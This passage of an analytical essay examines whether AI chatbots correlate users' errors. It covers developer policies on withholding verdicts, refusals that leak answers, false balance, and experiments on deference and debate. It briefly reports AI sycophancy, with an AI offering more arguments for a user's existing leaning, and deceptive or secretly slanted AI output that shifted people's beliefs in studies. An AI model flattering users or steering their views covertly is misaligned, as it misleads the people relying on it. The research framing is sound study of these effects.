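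Rogers' paradox and knowledge collapse differ in what happens as people learn less for themselves. In Rogers' model, the sources people copy become less reliable, so learning for oneself becomes worthwhile again and the decline stops. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, learning for oneself also loses value, because people lack the general knowledge to use what they learn. Rogers' model seems to be the better description of isolated facts, such as a person's address, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's of subjects where learning anything new requires a lot of background, such as medicine.

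The strict form of the paradox also requires the cost of finding out to be the same for everyone. Le let this cost vary from person to person between 0 and 0.6, with the AI writing 30 percent of the text. The AI's accuracy settled at 81 percent, and the average gain was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without an AI. The benefit went to people whose cost was high.

People gain even more if they can easily check the AI's answers and work out the answer themselves only when the AI is wrong. In Le's example with equal costs, the average gain rises to 0.93 when checking costs 0.05, and people who check write accurate text for the AI's next version to learn from. The benefit disappears in the example if checking costs 0.21 or more, and nobody has tested this with real users. Checking the date of a broadcast against a television archive may well be easy enough to be worthwhile, but checking a forecast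 of how a tax will affect employment could take nearly as much work as making one.

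## What withholding a verdict removes and what it leaves

If most people can't realistically check an AI's conclusion, the AI might do less harm by not giving one. It could refuse to answer, or it could describe the evidence and let readers draw their own conclusions. People would then have no common verdict to adopt, but everyone who read the same description would still be relying on the same account of the evidence.

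### The developers' case for restraint

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both ask for some restraint. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask for it partly because Claude talks to a great many people at once, so nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence for themselves and to avoid "a homogenization of views".

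They also suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, because its choice of reply works more like a policy than a single decision. The suggestion comes from a passage on harmful requests but applies equally well to shared mistakes. In the worked example, deferring to a good AI made individuals more accurate but made the majority of a very large crowd less accurate. The case for restraint is that the developer can protect the majority's accuracy, whereas no single user can do so by ignoring a good adviser.

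OpenAI puts more weight on freedom of thought. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, October 2025) calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy" and forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI has also argued that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) adds that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, because people can use it to explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective.

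Removing political bias would not make users' errors independent. An AI whose errors favour the left as often as the right has no slant on average, but it still gives all its users the same error on each question.

### Which questions the restraint covers

Neither company asks its models to withhold verdicts on well-supported facts. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do, but to remain accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics. Claude may say that a claim is false, and it may keep its opinions to itself without being dishonest. But Askell and colleagues consider deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy a violation of their honesty norms, which they call "epistemic cowardice".

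OpenAI's 2025 Spec said that on factual questions, the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give relevant context without taking a stance, but it should plainly call slavery and genocide wrong. The Spec also warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and the current edition, published on 29 October 2026, is organized around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from a guess about what they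 want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new edition and the previous one "philosophically and practically similar". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new edition.

Under either company's policy, a chatbot with good evidence for the date of the Boston footage should give the date. Withholding verdicts on facts like that would take more restraint than the developers ask for.

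The policies are less clear about factual questions on which informed people disagree. Askell and colleagues ask for several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and many disputes about economic policy fit that description. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes a sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, which lists possible revenue on one side, and lost investment and capital flight on the other. Each of these claims about effects could be right or wrong, but the sample gives no size or probability for any of them, so it gives a reader little help in judging which side is right about the facts.

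### Four ways to reply

An AI trying to leave room for people's own judgment can refuse to answer, list arguments on both sides, or give the evidence and its strength without a conclusion. It can also state a conclusion with a probability, which gives a verdict and tells people how far to trust it. The table shows what users of one AI still have in common after each kind of reply.

| Reply | Choice of evidence | Wording and order | Impression of balance | Verdict |
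|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None | None | A hint that the question is open | None, unless the refusal depends on the answer |
| Arguments on both sides | Shared | Shared | Equal space suggests equal support | None |
| Evidence with its strength | Shared | Shared | Depends on the AI's ratings, which are shared | Unstated, but often easy to work out |
| Conclusion with a probability | Shared, if the AI gives reasons | Shared, if the AI gives reasons | Depends on the probability, which is shared | Shared |

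Refusing to answer removes the AI's evidence along with its verdict, but the refusal itself can be informative. In a passage on keeping instructions confidential, OpenAI observes that refusing can reveal "a single bit of information", which is enough to convey the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a chatbot readily confirms genuine footage but declines to comment on fakes, its users will soon learn that a refusal means the footage is fake. To withhold the verdict, it would have to refuse in both cases.

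A refusal can also suggest that a settled question is open. OpenAI's 2025 Spec describes refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Refusing also leaves people's existing mistakes uncorrected. In the earlier example with 100 questions, if the AI refused them all, the majority would be wrong on 10 questions, as it was originally, instead of 8.

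When an AI gives arguments on both sides, every reader still gets the same arguments in the same words and order. Askell and colleagues ask for neutral terms in place of politically loaded ones, which makes the wording less slanted, but everyone still reads the same wording. A balanced answer can also leave the question's premise unchallenged. Someone who asks why MSNBC reused old footage and gets a balanced list of possible motives will probably conclude that the footage was old, even though the reply never addressed its date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 revision of the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

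Even when an AI gives no verdict, the order in which it presents the arguments can reduce accuracy as much as a wrong verdict would. Suppose 30 percent of readers cannot decide between the arguments and side with whichever comes last, while the rest are right with probability 0.6. If the AI puts the wrong side last for everyone, 42 percent of readers are right, the same as when 30 percent adopt a wrong verdict. If the order varied at random between readers, the undecided ones would split evenly and 57 percent of all readers would be right.

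Giving both sides equal space when one has much better evidence is often called *false balance*. On a yes-or-no question, it may do less harm than one would expect. If half of all readers decide the question is a toss-up and guess, the share who are right falls from 60 to 55 percent, so the majority is still right. But a wrong source can now overturn that majority if only 9 percent of readers follow it, instead of 17.

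False balance does more harm to a crowd's average. Suppose the truth is 100, and an AI reports a well-supported estimate of 95 and a poorly supported one of 25 as if they were equally good. Readers who take the midpoint all arrive at 60, and adding more such readers won't bring the crowd's average closer to 100.

To prevent this, the 2025 Spec instructs the model to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". But widely accepted views can have weak evidential support. The popular answers to most of Gapminder's questions were wrong, so a summary that gave answers space according to their popularity would have repeated the public's mistakes.

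Giving **evidence with its strength** comes close to stating a verdict, because the user has to supply only the starting odds and the multiplication. Suppose an AI describes three clues about whether a film is recent, and says the first is four times as likely to turn up for a recent film as for an old one, the second three times as likely, and the third half as likely. If the clues are independent given the film's true age, these ratings multiply to 4 × 3 × ½ = 6. Someone who started with even odds should then put the odds that the film is recent at 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent.

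Readers can still use what they know themselves. A reader with separate reasons to think the film old, who started at odds of 1 to 10, would end at 6 to 10, or 38 percent. If that reader had adopted the AI's verdict instead, the crowd would have lost those separate reasons. But everyone still shares any mistakes in the ratings. If the first clue was worthless, all readers end up with odds four times too high.

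When an AI states a conclusion with a probability, everyone gets the same verdict, but the probability can show them when to rely on it less. Askell and colleagues ask for this *calibration*, saying that Claude should convey exactly as much confidence as it has. Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, of which 9 are wrong. It is 97.5 percent sure of 80 of them, 2 of which are wrong, and 65 percent sure of the other 20, 7 of which are wrong.

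If people are right 60 percent of the time on their own, a crowd in which 30 percent follow every verdict is wrong on all 9 questions the AI gets wrong. If 30 percent follow the confident verdicts but only 10 percent follow the doubtful ones, 54 percent of people are right even when a doubtful verdict is wrong, and the majority errs on only 2 questions. For this to work, people only need to trust the AI less when it reports lower confidence, and they don't have to be able to spot its mistakes. If the AI is overconfident, though, people who rely on its probabilities will be more likely to follow it on the wrong questions.

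### Readers of one summary are not independent

Suppose an AI never states a verdict, and its summary of the evidence is fair on 95 percent of questions and misleading on the other 5 percent. Everyone reads the same summary, then answers the question alone. Each reader is right with probability 0.7 after a fair summary and 0.3 after a misleading one.

Like the jurors in the hot and cool courtroom, these readers are conditionally independent given the kind of summary they read, but their errors are correlated overall. The covariance between two readers is the variance of the probability they share, which is 0.95 × 0.05 × (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.0076. In the worked example where 30 percent of people followed an AI's verdicts, the covariance was 0.0081. By this measure the two crowds are almost equally dependent, although none of the summary readers saw a verdict.

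Even a very large crowd of these readers is right on only 95 percent of questions. It faces the same limit as Dietrich and List's jurors, with the AI's summary in place of the courtroom evidence.

Withholding a verdict can achieve conditional independence at most, and only if readers have no other relevant influence in common, such as a newspaper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that holding common causes fixed does not make votes independent if the votes also influence one another. Readers' conclusions may therefore not be even conditionally independent if they see what other people concluded from the summary, for example in the replies under a post.

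### Errors of evidence and errors of conclusion

An AI can mislead a crowd by presenting misleading evidence or by drawing the wrong conclusion from fair evidence. Withholding the verdict can prevent only the second kind of error. In an invented example of 100 questions, the AI presents evidence that misleads most readers on 5. Its verdict is wrong on those 5 and on 4 others where its evidence is fair.

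| What the crowd does | Errors where evidence misleads | Errors where evidence is fair | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI's verdicts | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Judges the summaries, and most readers handle every fair one correctly | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Judges the summaries, and most readers misread 10 fair ones | 5 | 10 | 85 |

Withholding helps this crowd if most people misread fewer than 4 of the fair summaries. It does not matter whether those summaries are for the same questions the AI gets wrong, because the comparison depends only on the total number of errors.

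Two further cases complete the condition. An AI may reach the right verdict although its summary misleads, for instance because it left out the fact that persuaded it. Readers may also see through a misleading summary because of something they know themselves. In general, then, withholding makes the majority more accurate when

fair summaries most readers misread + misleading summaries with a right verdict < fair summaries with a wrong verdict + misleading summaries most readers see through

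The condition concerns what *most* readers do. If each reader misreads 40 percent of fair summaries, but the mistakes are spread evenly so that 60 percent of readers are right on every question, the majority of a large crowd will be right every time. But even if only 12 percent of readers are wrong on average, most can be wrong on some questions if the mistakes are concentrated there. Technical subjects seem most likely to produce such questions, because a fair summary of evidence about a tax, for example, can still lead many readers to make the same mistake in reasoning. As AIs get better at drawing conclusions, they will reach fewer wrong verdicts from fair evidence, and withholding verdicts will then help only if readers improve too.

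Withholding a verdict can make the majority slightly more accurate while making individuals much less accurate. If readers are right with probability 0.7 after a fair summary and 0.3 after a misleading one, the majority vote of a large crowd gets 95 of 100 questions right, but the average reader gets only 68. Someone who followed the AI's verdict would get 91. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a question that a referendum will settle, but it is hard to defend when someone is asking about their own medicine.

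Giving people both the evidence and the AI's verdict can sometimes make the majority more accurate than withholding the verdict or having everyone follow it. Suppose readers judging a fair summary are right with probability 0.7, except on 10 questions that most of them misread, where the probability is 0.4. Suppose also that the AI reaches 4 wrong verdicts from fair evidence, all on other questions. If 20 percent of people adopt the verdict and the rest judge the summary themselves, 56 percent are right on those 4 questions and 52 percent are right on the 10 that most would have misread. The majority is then right on 95 questions, compared with 91 if everyone follows the verdict and 85 if nobody sees it. This result holds when between about 17 and 29 percent of people adopt the verdict. It also depends on readers and the AI making different mistakes. If all 4 of the AI's errors were among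 the 10 questions that most readers misread, the majority would be right on only 91.

The illustration treats evidence and conclusion as separate, which probably makes withholding look better than it is. An AI that has reached a wrong conclusion is likely to select evidence that supports it. If 8 of its 9 wrong verdicts came with misleading summaries, deleting the verdicts could save the majority from only one error. Grok's mistake about the Boston footage shows how this might happen. The draft note that probably misled it listed three links, all about protests in 2017. A reply that offered those links without a verdict could still have left many readers believing the footage dated from 2017. Careful readers who opened the links would have found that none supported the claim, whether or not the reply included a verdict.

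### Where people turn instead

A person whose chatbot will not give an answer may look for one elsewhere, by searching the web, consulting a news outlet they trust or asking another AI. Each of these is a shared influence on the people who use it and can therefore correlate their errors. A web search may also lead straight to another AI's verdict.

In the worked example, 30 percent of people defer to an AI and the others are right with probability 0.6. The next table shows what happens if those 30 percent adopt a verdict from another source instead.

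| Where the 30 percent turn | Average person | Very large crowd |
|---|---|---|
| To the original AI, right 90% of the time | 69% | 90% |
| To one other source, right 80% of the time | 66% | 80% |
| To three sources in equal numbers, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 66% | 99% |
| To two partisan outlets in equal numbers, which always contradict each other | 57% | almost 100% |
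| To nobody | 60% | almost 100% |

A defender of restraint can point to the third and fourth rows. People who follow several rival sources share fewer errors than people who all follow one, so the public can gain even if each source is less accurate than the AI. Two partisan outlets that always disagree don't harm the majority's accuracy, because one of them is always right and their followers cancel out. Even if the followers are split unevenly, the majority stays right as long as the outlet that is wrong has less than about 73 percent of them.

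How well this defence works depends on how often the rival sources repeat each other. Suppose the three sources sometimes all carry the same report and otherwise err independently. The majority is then more accurate than it was with the AI only if the sources carry the same report on fewer than about 48 percent of questions. Three newspapers that print the same agency's stories could easily exceed that limit on foreign news. The calculation for partisan outlets also assumes that the other 70 percent of people judge independently and are usually right, which may be false on a question where party loyalty shapes their answers too.

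If some AI companies withhold verdicts, deference could become concentrated on another company's AI. Suppose 10 percent of the public defers to each of three AIs, whose errors are as correlated as those measured between real models. By the earlier estimate, the majority of a very large crowd is then wrong about 2.2 percent of the time. Now suppose two of the AIs stop giving verdicts. If none of their users move, only 10 percent of the public defers to any AI, and the majority is almost always right. But if more than a third of their users switch to the remaining AI, more than one sixth of the public defers to it, and the majority is wrong whenever that AI is, which is 10 percent of the time. This is a plausible risk, since Grok declined to judge only 2 percent of the posts that Wack and Warren examined. The number of people who would switch has to be measured, but it probably depends on how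 unsatisfying the reply is. A flat refusal seems more likely to drive people away than a useful summary.

Critics of restraint can answer that a false appearance of balance is also a shared error, and that rival AIs may not correct it. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong post about the 2024 edition, calls the company's approach "well-intentioned but crude", objects to its "bothsidesism", and would rather have AI distinguish sharply between facts and values. If several companies train their models to present two sides whenever a topic is politically sensitive, someone who switches chatbots will get the same impression that the evidence is evenly divided. Whether experts are divided is a factual question, and all of these users would get it wrong in the same way.

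Both companies try to prevent this with policies that require plain answers where the evidence is clear. But the AI has to decide which questions are settled. If it decides wrongly, everyone who asks gets a list of arguments on a settled question or a verdict on an open one.

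## Tests of advice that gives no verdict

Withholding a verdict protects a crowd only if people judge the evidence well without the verdict and don't all misjudge the evidence in the same way. An experiment can test this by comparing people who see an AI's verdict with people who don't, provided it measures how strongly errors correlate within each group or how often each group's majority is right. Few studies of AI advice measure either. Spiro similarly complains that research on AI forecasting has neglected the correlation between models' errors.

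### Equal accuracy, different errors

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims, using Wikipedia, to fool readers. The group that saw only the claims was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a group that also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim and 74 percent for a group that saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. A fourth group saw two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides, and a fifth saw the passages and the verdict together.

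Passages and verdicts led to equal average accuracy. But the results differed greatly between the claims ChatGPT judged correctly, which made up 78 percent of the total, and the claims it got wrong.

| What people saw | People right when the verdict was right | People right when the verdict was wrong | Resulting error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.01 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.06 |
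| Verdict with explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.25 |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.02 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.19 |

The last column is calculated from the other two by the method used earlier for readers of a single summary. This assumes that all claims within a column were equally hard. Some were harder than others, so the true correlations are probably higher. Even so, people who saw the verdict shared far more of their errors than people who saw passages or both sides.

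When ChatGPT was wrong, most people who saw its verdict were wrong too. Of those who saw passages or two-sided arguments instead, slightly more than half were right. But each group had only 16 people, who each judged about four such claims, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way and the true share could be below half. Each group also gave only 320 answers across the test's 200 claims, fewer than two per claim, which is too few to determine the majority view on any one claim.

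The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many errors withholding the verdict could prevent. The passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5 percent of the claims, but ChatGPT still gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of those claims. These errors made up about 16 of its 22 wrong verdicts per 100 claims. But the model was GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind.

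Newer models' errors may also be harder to spot. When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed the claim.

The two-sided arguments sometimes revealed the verdict, because ChatGPT argued for the same answer on both sides despite its instructions. People noticed, and this agreement accounted for 27 percent of the reasons they gave for their judgments. Withholding the verdict also had drawbacks. People who saw both sides were right only about 69 percent of the time overall, and reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation.

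### Two advisers who disagree

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested two-sided advice on a politically divisive subject, COVID-19. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about it before and after consulting GPT-4o. In some sessions two copies of the model argued opposite sides, and in others a single adviser argued for one side, chosen at random.

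With two advisers, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, and both groups of participants gained about 7 points. With one adviser, it fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, but that change averages large shifts in opposite directions. According to the paper, about 61 percent of judgments were right before the conversation, whichever side the adviser went on to argue. Afterwards, 84 percent were right if the adviser had argued for the truth and 37 percent if it had argued against the truth.

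The comparison is biased toward the two-adviser format, because the single adviser was wrong about half the time and real chatbots are much more accurate. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90 percent of the time, about 79 percent of their judgments would be right, more than with two advisers. The average person would do better with the single adviser whenever it was right more than about 70 percent of the time.

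A majority vote could still be more accurate with two advisers than with one. If 70 percent of people were right on every claim, the majority of a large crowd would always be right, whereas with a single adviser it would be wrong whenever the adviser was. But Rahman and colleagues do not report how the errors were distributed across claims. Their 448 two-adviser sessions covered up to 121 claims, or about four sessions per claim, and the 30 percent of judgments that were wrong may have been concentrated on claims that misled most people.

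An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), found no benefit from a second AI adviser. People answering questions about a story were right 78 percent of the time after an AI debate and 80 percent after hearing from one AI. With human advisers, they were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing from one person. The AI debaters often repeated themselves and quoted the story less than half as densely as the human debaters did. A second side seems to help only if it adds evidence that the first left out.

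### Explanations that leave out the answer

None of these experiments removed only the verdict from an AI's explanation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) came closer. Participants looked at pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. In one experiment, a simulated AI recommended a meal and explained why. In another, with different participants, it gave only the explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat.

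Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement on a scale where 1 means all of a person's earlier errors disappeared. People improved by 0.42 with the explanation alone, compared with 0.16 on questions without help. They also improved more on later, unaided questions about the same foods (0.34 compared with 0.14). With a recommendation and an explanation, people improved while they had this help, but they learned no more than they did without it. They also learned nothing extra when they had to choose a meal before seeing the recommendation.

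This suggests that people think harder about evidence when they aren't given the answer. But the simulated AI was always right, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice bad evidence. If an explanation wrongly described a food as rich in protein, those who learned from it might all repeat the mistake later without the AI. People also needed only one short step to get from the explanation to the answer, while evidence about a disputed film clip or a tax usually leaves them with much more to work out.

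In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned an AI's explanations into questions. Their 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid, and recognized flawed ones more often when the AI asked questions than when it explained or gave no feedback. This system, too, was always right. It based its questions on its own classification of each statement, so if it had been wrong, it would have asked everyone misleading questions.

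The forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues measured the crowd's accuracy, but its control group only partly tests the effect of withholding forecasts. That group's assistant was told not to give forecasts, but it was also a weaker model, so any difference between the groups could come from the missing forecasts or from poorer help in general. A fair comparison would give everyone the same model and tell it not to give forecasts in one group.

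### Influence without a stated conclusion

An AI can also push many people in one direction without stating a conclusion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. In a later survey, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion the other way by a similar amount.

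Only 10 percent of participants who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, noticed the slant and thought its suggestions were unbalanced. The survey question has no agreed answer, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone became less accurate. On a factual question, though, if 60 percent of people would have answered correctly, a shift of ten percentage points to the wrong answer would produce a tie.

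An AI's reasons can mislead people more than its verdict does. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people rated news headlines. Deceptive AI explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong true-or-false label did. An AI that dropped the label but kept such an explanation might therefore remove only the less harmful part of its advice.

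One protection against correlated errors is for people to read the sources themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged claims using an AI's prediction and two source documents, and some also saw a written explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, reports that people consulted the documents in every condition, but less often when they also saw an explanation. If the same happens with chatbots, adding an AI's summary to a list of sources will make people rely more on the summary. But every participant saw the AI's prediction, so the study does not show how people use sources when the AI gives no verdict.

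Tailoring arguments to each user does not seem to keep people's judgments apart either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks and asked which way they were leaning before some of them talked to an AI. The AI offered 63 percent more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the AI than if they had not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected them to move further apart.

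Real chatbots may therefore preserve people's separate opinions less well than the sycophantic AI in the earlier calculation did. Whether that harms a crowd depends on what people converge on. On tasks with a correct answer, the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the movement was towards the truth. The paper doesn't report error correlations, so we can't tell how much was towards shared mistakes.

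### People who would have said "I don't know"

A verdict can also change the majority answer by getting people to answer who would otherwise have declined. Suppose a third of the public would decline to answer a yes-or-no question, and 60 percent of the rest are right. Then 40 percent of the public answer correctly and about 27 percent incorrectly. If more than two in five of those who would have declined adopt a wrong verdict instead, the wrong answer takes the lead, even though nobody else has changed their answer. If everyone who would have declined had guessed instead, their answers would have split evenly and the right answer would have kept its lead.

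In the five film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants who were not paid for accuracy declined to answer 17 to 44 percent of the questions without AI and 1 to 6 percent with it. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in search summaries, the share fell from 35 to 1 percent. Paying participants for accuracy restored only a little of this caution. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants who were not paid for accuracy gave an average rating of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

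These participants may have deferred to the AI more often than the 67 percent calculated earlier. In the experiments behind that figure, the AI's advice came from 18 stored replies, three for each question. One reply described a turtle as green, which is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. If the researchers marked that reply correct, someone who copied every reply would have been right about 6 percent of the time, and the implied deference rate would rise to about 84 percent.

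The experiments don't show what would have happened to a majority vote. Participants who asked the same question saw one of three AI replies at random, so one might read that a team wore blue and another that it wore yellow. Their wrong answers were more divided than they would be if everyone got the same reply. The AI always supplied an answer. People might go back to saying "I don't know" if it refused or gave only evidence, but they might also guess or ask another chatbot.

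### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment needs many answers to each question and enough questions that the AI gets wrong. Researchers could ask a current chatbot a large pool of yes-or-no questions with documented answers, including politically disputed facts such as whether a broadcaster passed off old footage as new, and save its replies. They would then choose 160 questions that the chatbot got right and 40 that it got wrong. Experts who had not seen the chatbot's verdicts would rate whether the evidence in each reply was fair or misleading, to separate errors in the evidence from errors in the conclusion.

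About 8,000 participants would be divided at random into four equal groups:

- **No AI.** They can search the web, but without AI summaries.
- **Verdict.** They see the chatbot's saved reply, with its evidence and its conclusion.
- **Evidence only.** They see the same reply without the conclusion or any sentence that gives it away.
- **Refusal.** The chatbot declines every question, so that a refusal carries no hint about the answer. Participants can then look anywhere, including other chatbots, and the researchers record where they go.

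Each person would answer 20 questions, including four that the AI gets wrong, and could choose "I don't know" for any of them. Nobody would learn the correct answers until the end, because feedback would teach people when to distrust the AI. Each question would have 200 responses from each group, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the majority. However, if 55 percent of the public would get a question right, the majority in a sample of 200 would still be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

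The main outcome is how many questions the majority of each group gets right, counted separately for questions the AI gets right and questions it gets wrong. The researchers would also calculate the error correlation within each group, from how much the share of right answers varies between questions after allowing for chance. The group without AI is the baseline. The cancer experiment by He and colleagues used comparable measures.

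If errors in the evidence-only group were almost as correlated as in the verdict group, withholding the verdict would have failed to restore independence. If they were much less correlated, withholding it could still make the majority less accurate, depending on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that removing the verdict corrected the majority on 20 of the 40 questions the AI gets wrong, but made it wrong on 16 of the 160 the AI gets right. The majority would be right on four more questions overall. If the AI were wrong on only 5 percent of questions, the same rates would correct about 2.5 majority errors per 100 questions and cause about 9.5 new ones. At these rates, withholding the verdict would help only if the AI were wrong on more than about one question in six.

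## Recovering independent judgments from people who share an AI

If a thousand people consult the same AI and then give the same answer, their agreement may show little more than what the AI said. Anyone pooling their judgments, such as the organizer of a forecasting panel, needs to know how much of the agreement is independent evidence. The organizer may be able to collect judgments before people consult the AI, or estimate the AI's influence afterwards and remove it.

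### What agreement proves

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. One of Goldman's counterexamples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but additional followers give an outsider no further reason to accept the guru's view.

The proof uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If two people, X and Y, both believe the claim, the ratio for their combined testimony is:

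ratio for X × (probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

A blind follower agrees with X whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities in the brackets are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false, because the ratio in the brackets is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

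Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and an outsider starts with even odds on whether a film is recent. A person who always repeats the AI's verdict tells the outsider that the film is recent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, so the odds become 9 to 1. A second person, who repeats 80 percent of the AI's verdicts whether or not they are right, says the same. The likelihood ratio for the two reports together is 0.72/0.08, which is still 9. If the second person had instead judged independently and was right 80 percent of the time, the combined ratio would have been 0.72/0.02, or 36.

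A few independent people can therefore outweigh any number of followers. If three people who are each right 80 percent of the time independently conclude that the film is old, their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 in favour of "old". Dividing this by the AI's opposing ratio of 9 gives odds of about 7 to 1 that the film is old, even if a million people repeat the AI's verdict.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may assume independence until we have evidence against it. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often share a common influence, even when they don't influence each other. The same answer applies to people who use the same chatbot.

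### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007) rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, explains the objection using a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast may know little about the weather but a lot about which forecasters have been right before. Their agreement is then evidence that this forecaster is reliable, and so that the forecast is correct.

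Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates it with a logic exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. If Chad checks the answer first, or at least considers whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement seems to add some evidence that the answer is right. Lackey concedes that pure parroting adds none, but says this is because someone who merely parrots isn't forming beliefs rationally.

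Barnett accepts that checking matters and shows that Goldman's side can account for it. Suppose Chad would find and correct half of Beth's mistakes. He is then twice as likely to agree with her when she is right as when she is wrong. If someone checked the AI's verdict on the film equally well, their agreement would raise the odds from 9:1 to 18:1. But if Chad checks and never changes anything, his agreement adds no evidence.

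Choosing a reliable source is different from checking an answer. If we already know that Chad considers Beth reliable and will copy her, his answer to a question gives us no new evidence. Barnett points out that we would have the same reason to trust Beth if Chad had missed the exam. Our reason is his opinion of her, which he does not form again for every question.

An AI's popularity can therefore be some evidence that it is generally accurate, to the extent that its users can judge this, but it is not new evidence about each answer they repeat. Users may be poor judges of accuracy. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the correct answers adopted a consistently unhelpful AI's answers more often than a helpful one's.

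Barnett also describes a case without copying. Millions of people judge a chick's sex by how it struts, and one person judges it by how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", an outsider should be undecided, because there is only one verdict from each method. People who put the same question to the same AI are in much the same position as the millions, even if each of them discovered the AI alone and never spoke to another user.

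Real users partly follow an AI's advice and partly judge for themselves. The datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed allow a rough estimate of how strongly their agreement with the AI indicates that it is right. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. Before seeing its advice, people agreed with about 73 percent of its right verdicts and 43 percent of its wrong ones, a ratio of 1.7. After seeing it, some of those who had disagreed switched, and people then agreed with about 82 percent of the right verdicts and 55 percent of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5. One advised person's agreement is therefore still evidence that the AI is right, though weaker than it would have been without the advice. A thousand people's agreement is much weaker evidence than multiplying their individual ratios would suggest, because people tend to misjudge the same cases.

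### Counting the same information twice

Many people do not work out that several reports share a source, even when they could. To test this, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked laboratory participants to estimate an unknown number. In one version, participants received several independent signals. In the other, they received one signal directly, and each of the other messages was the average of that signal and a new one.

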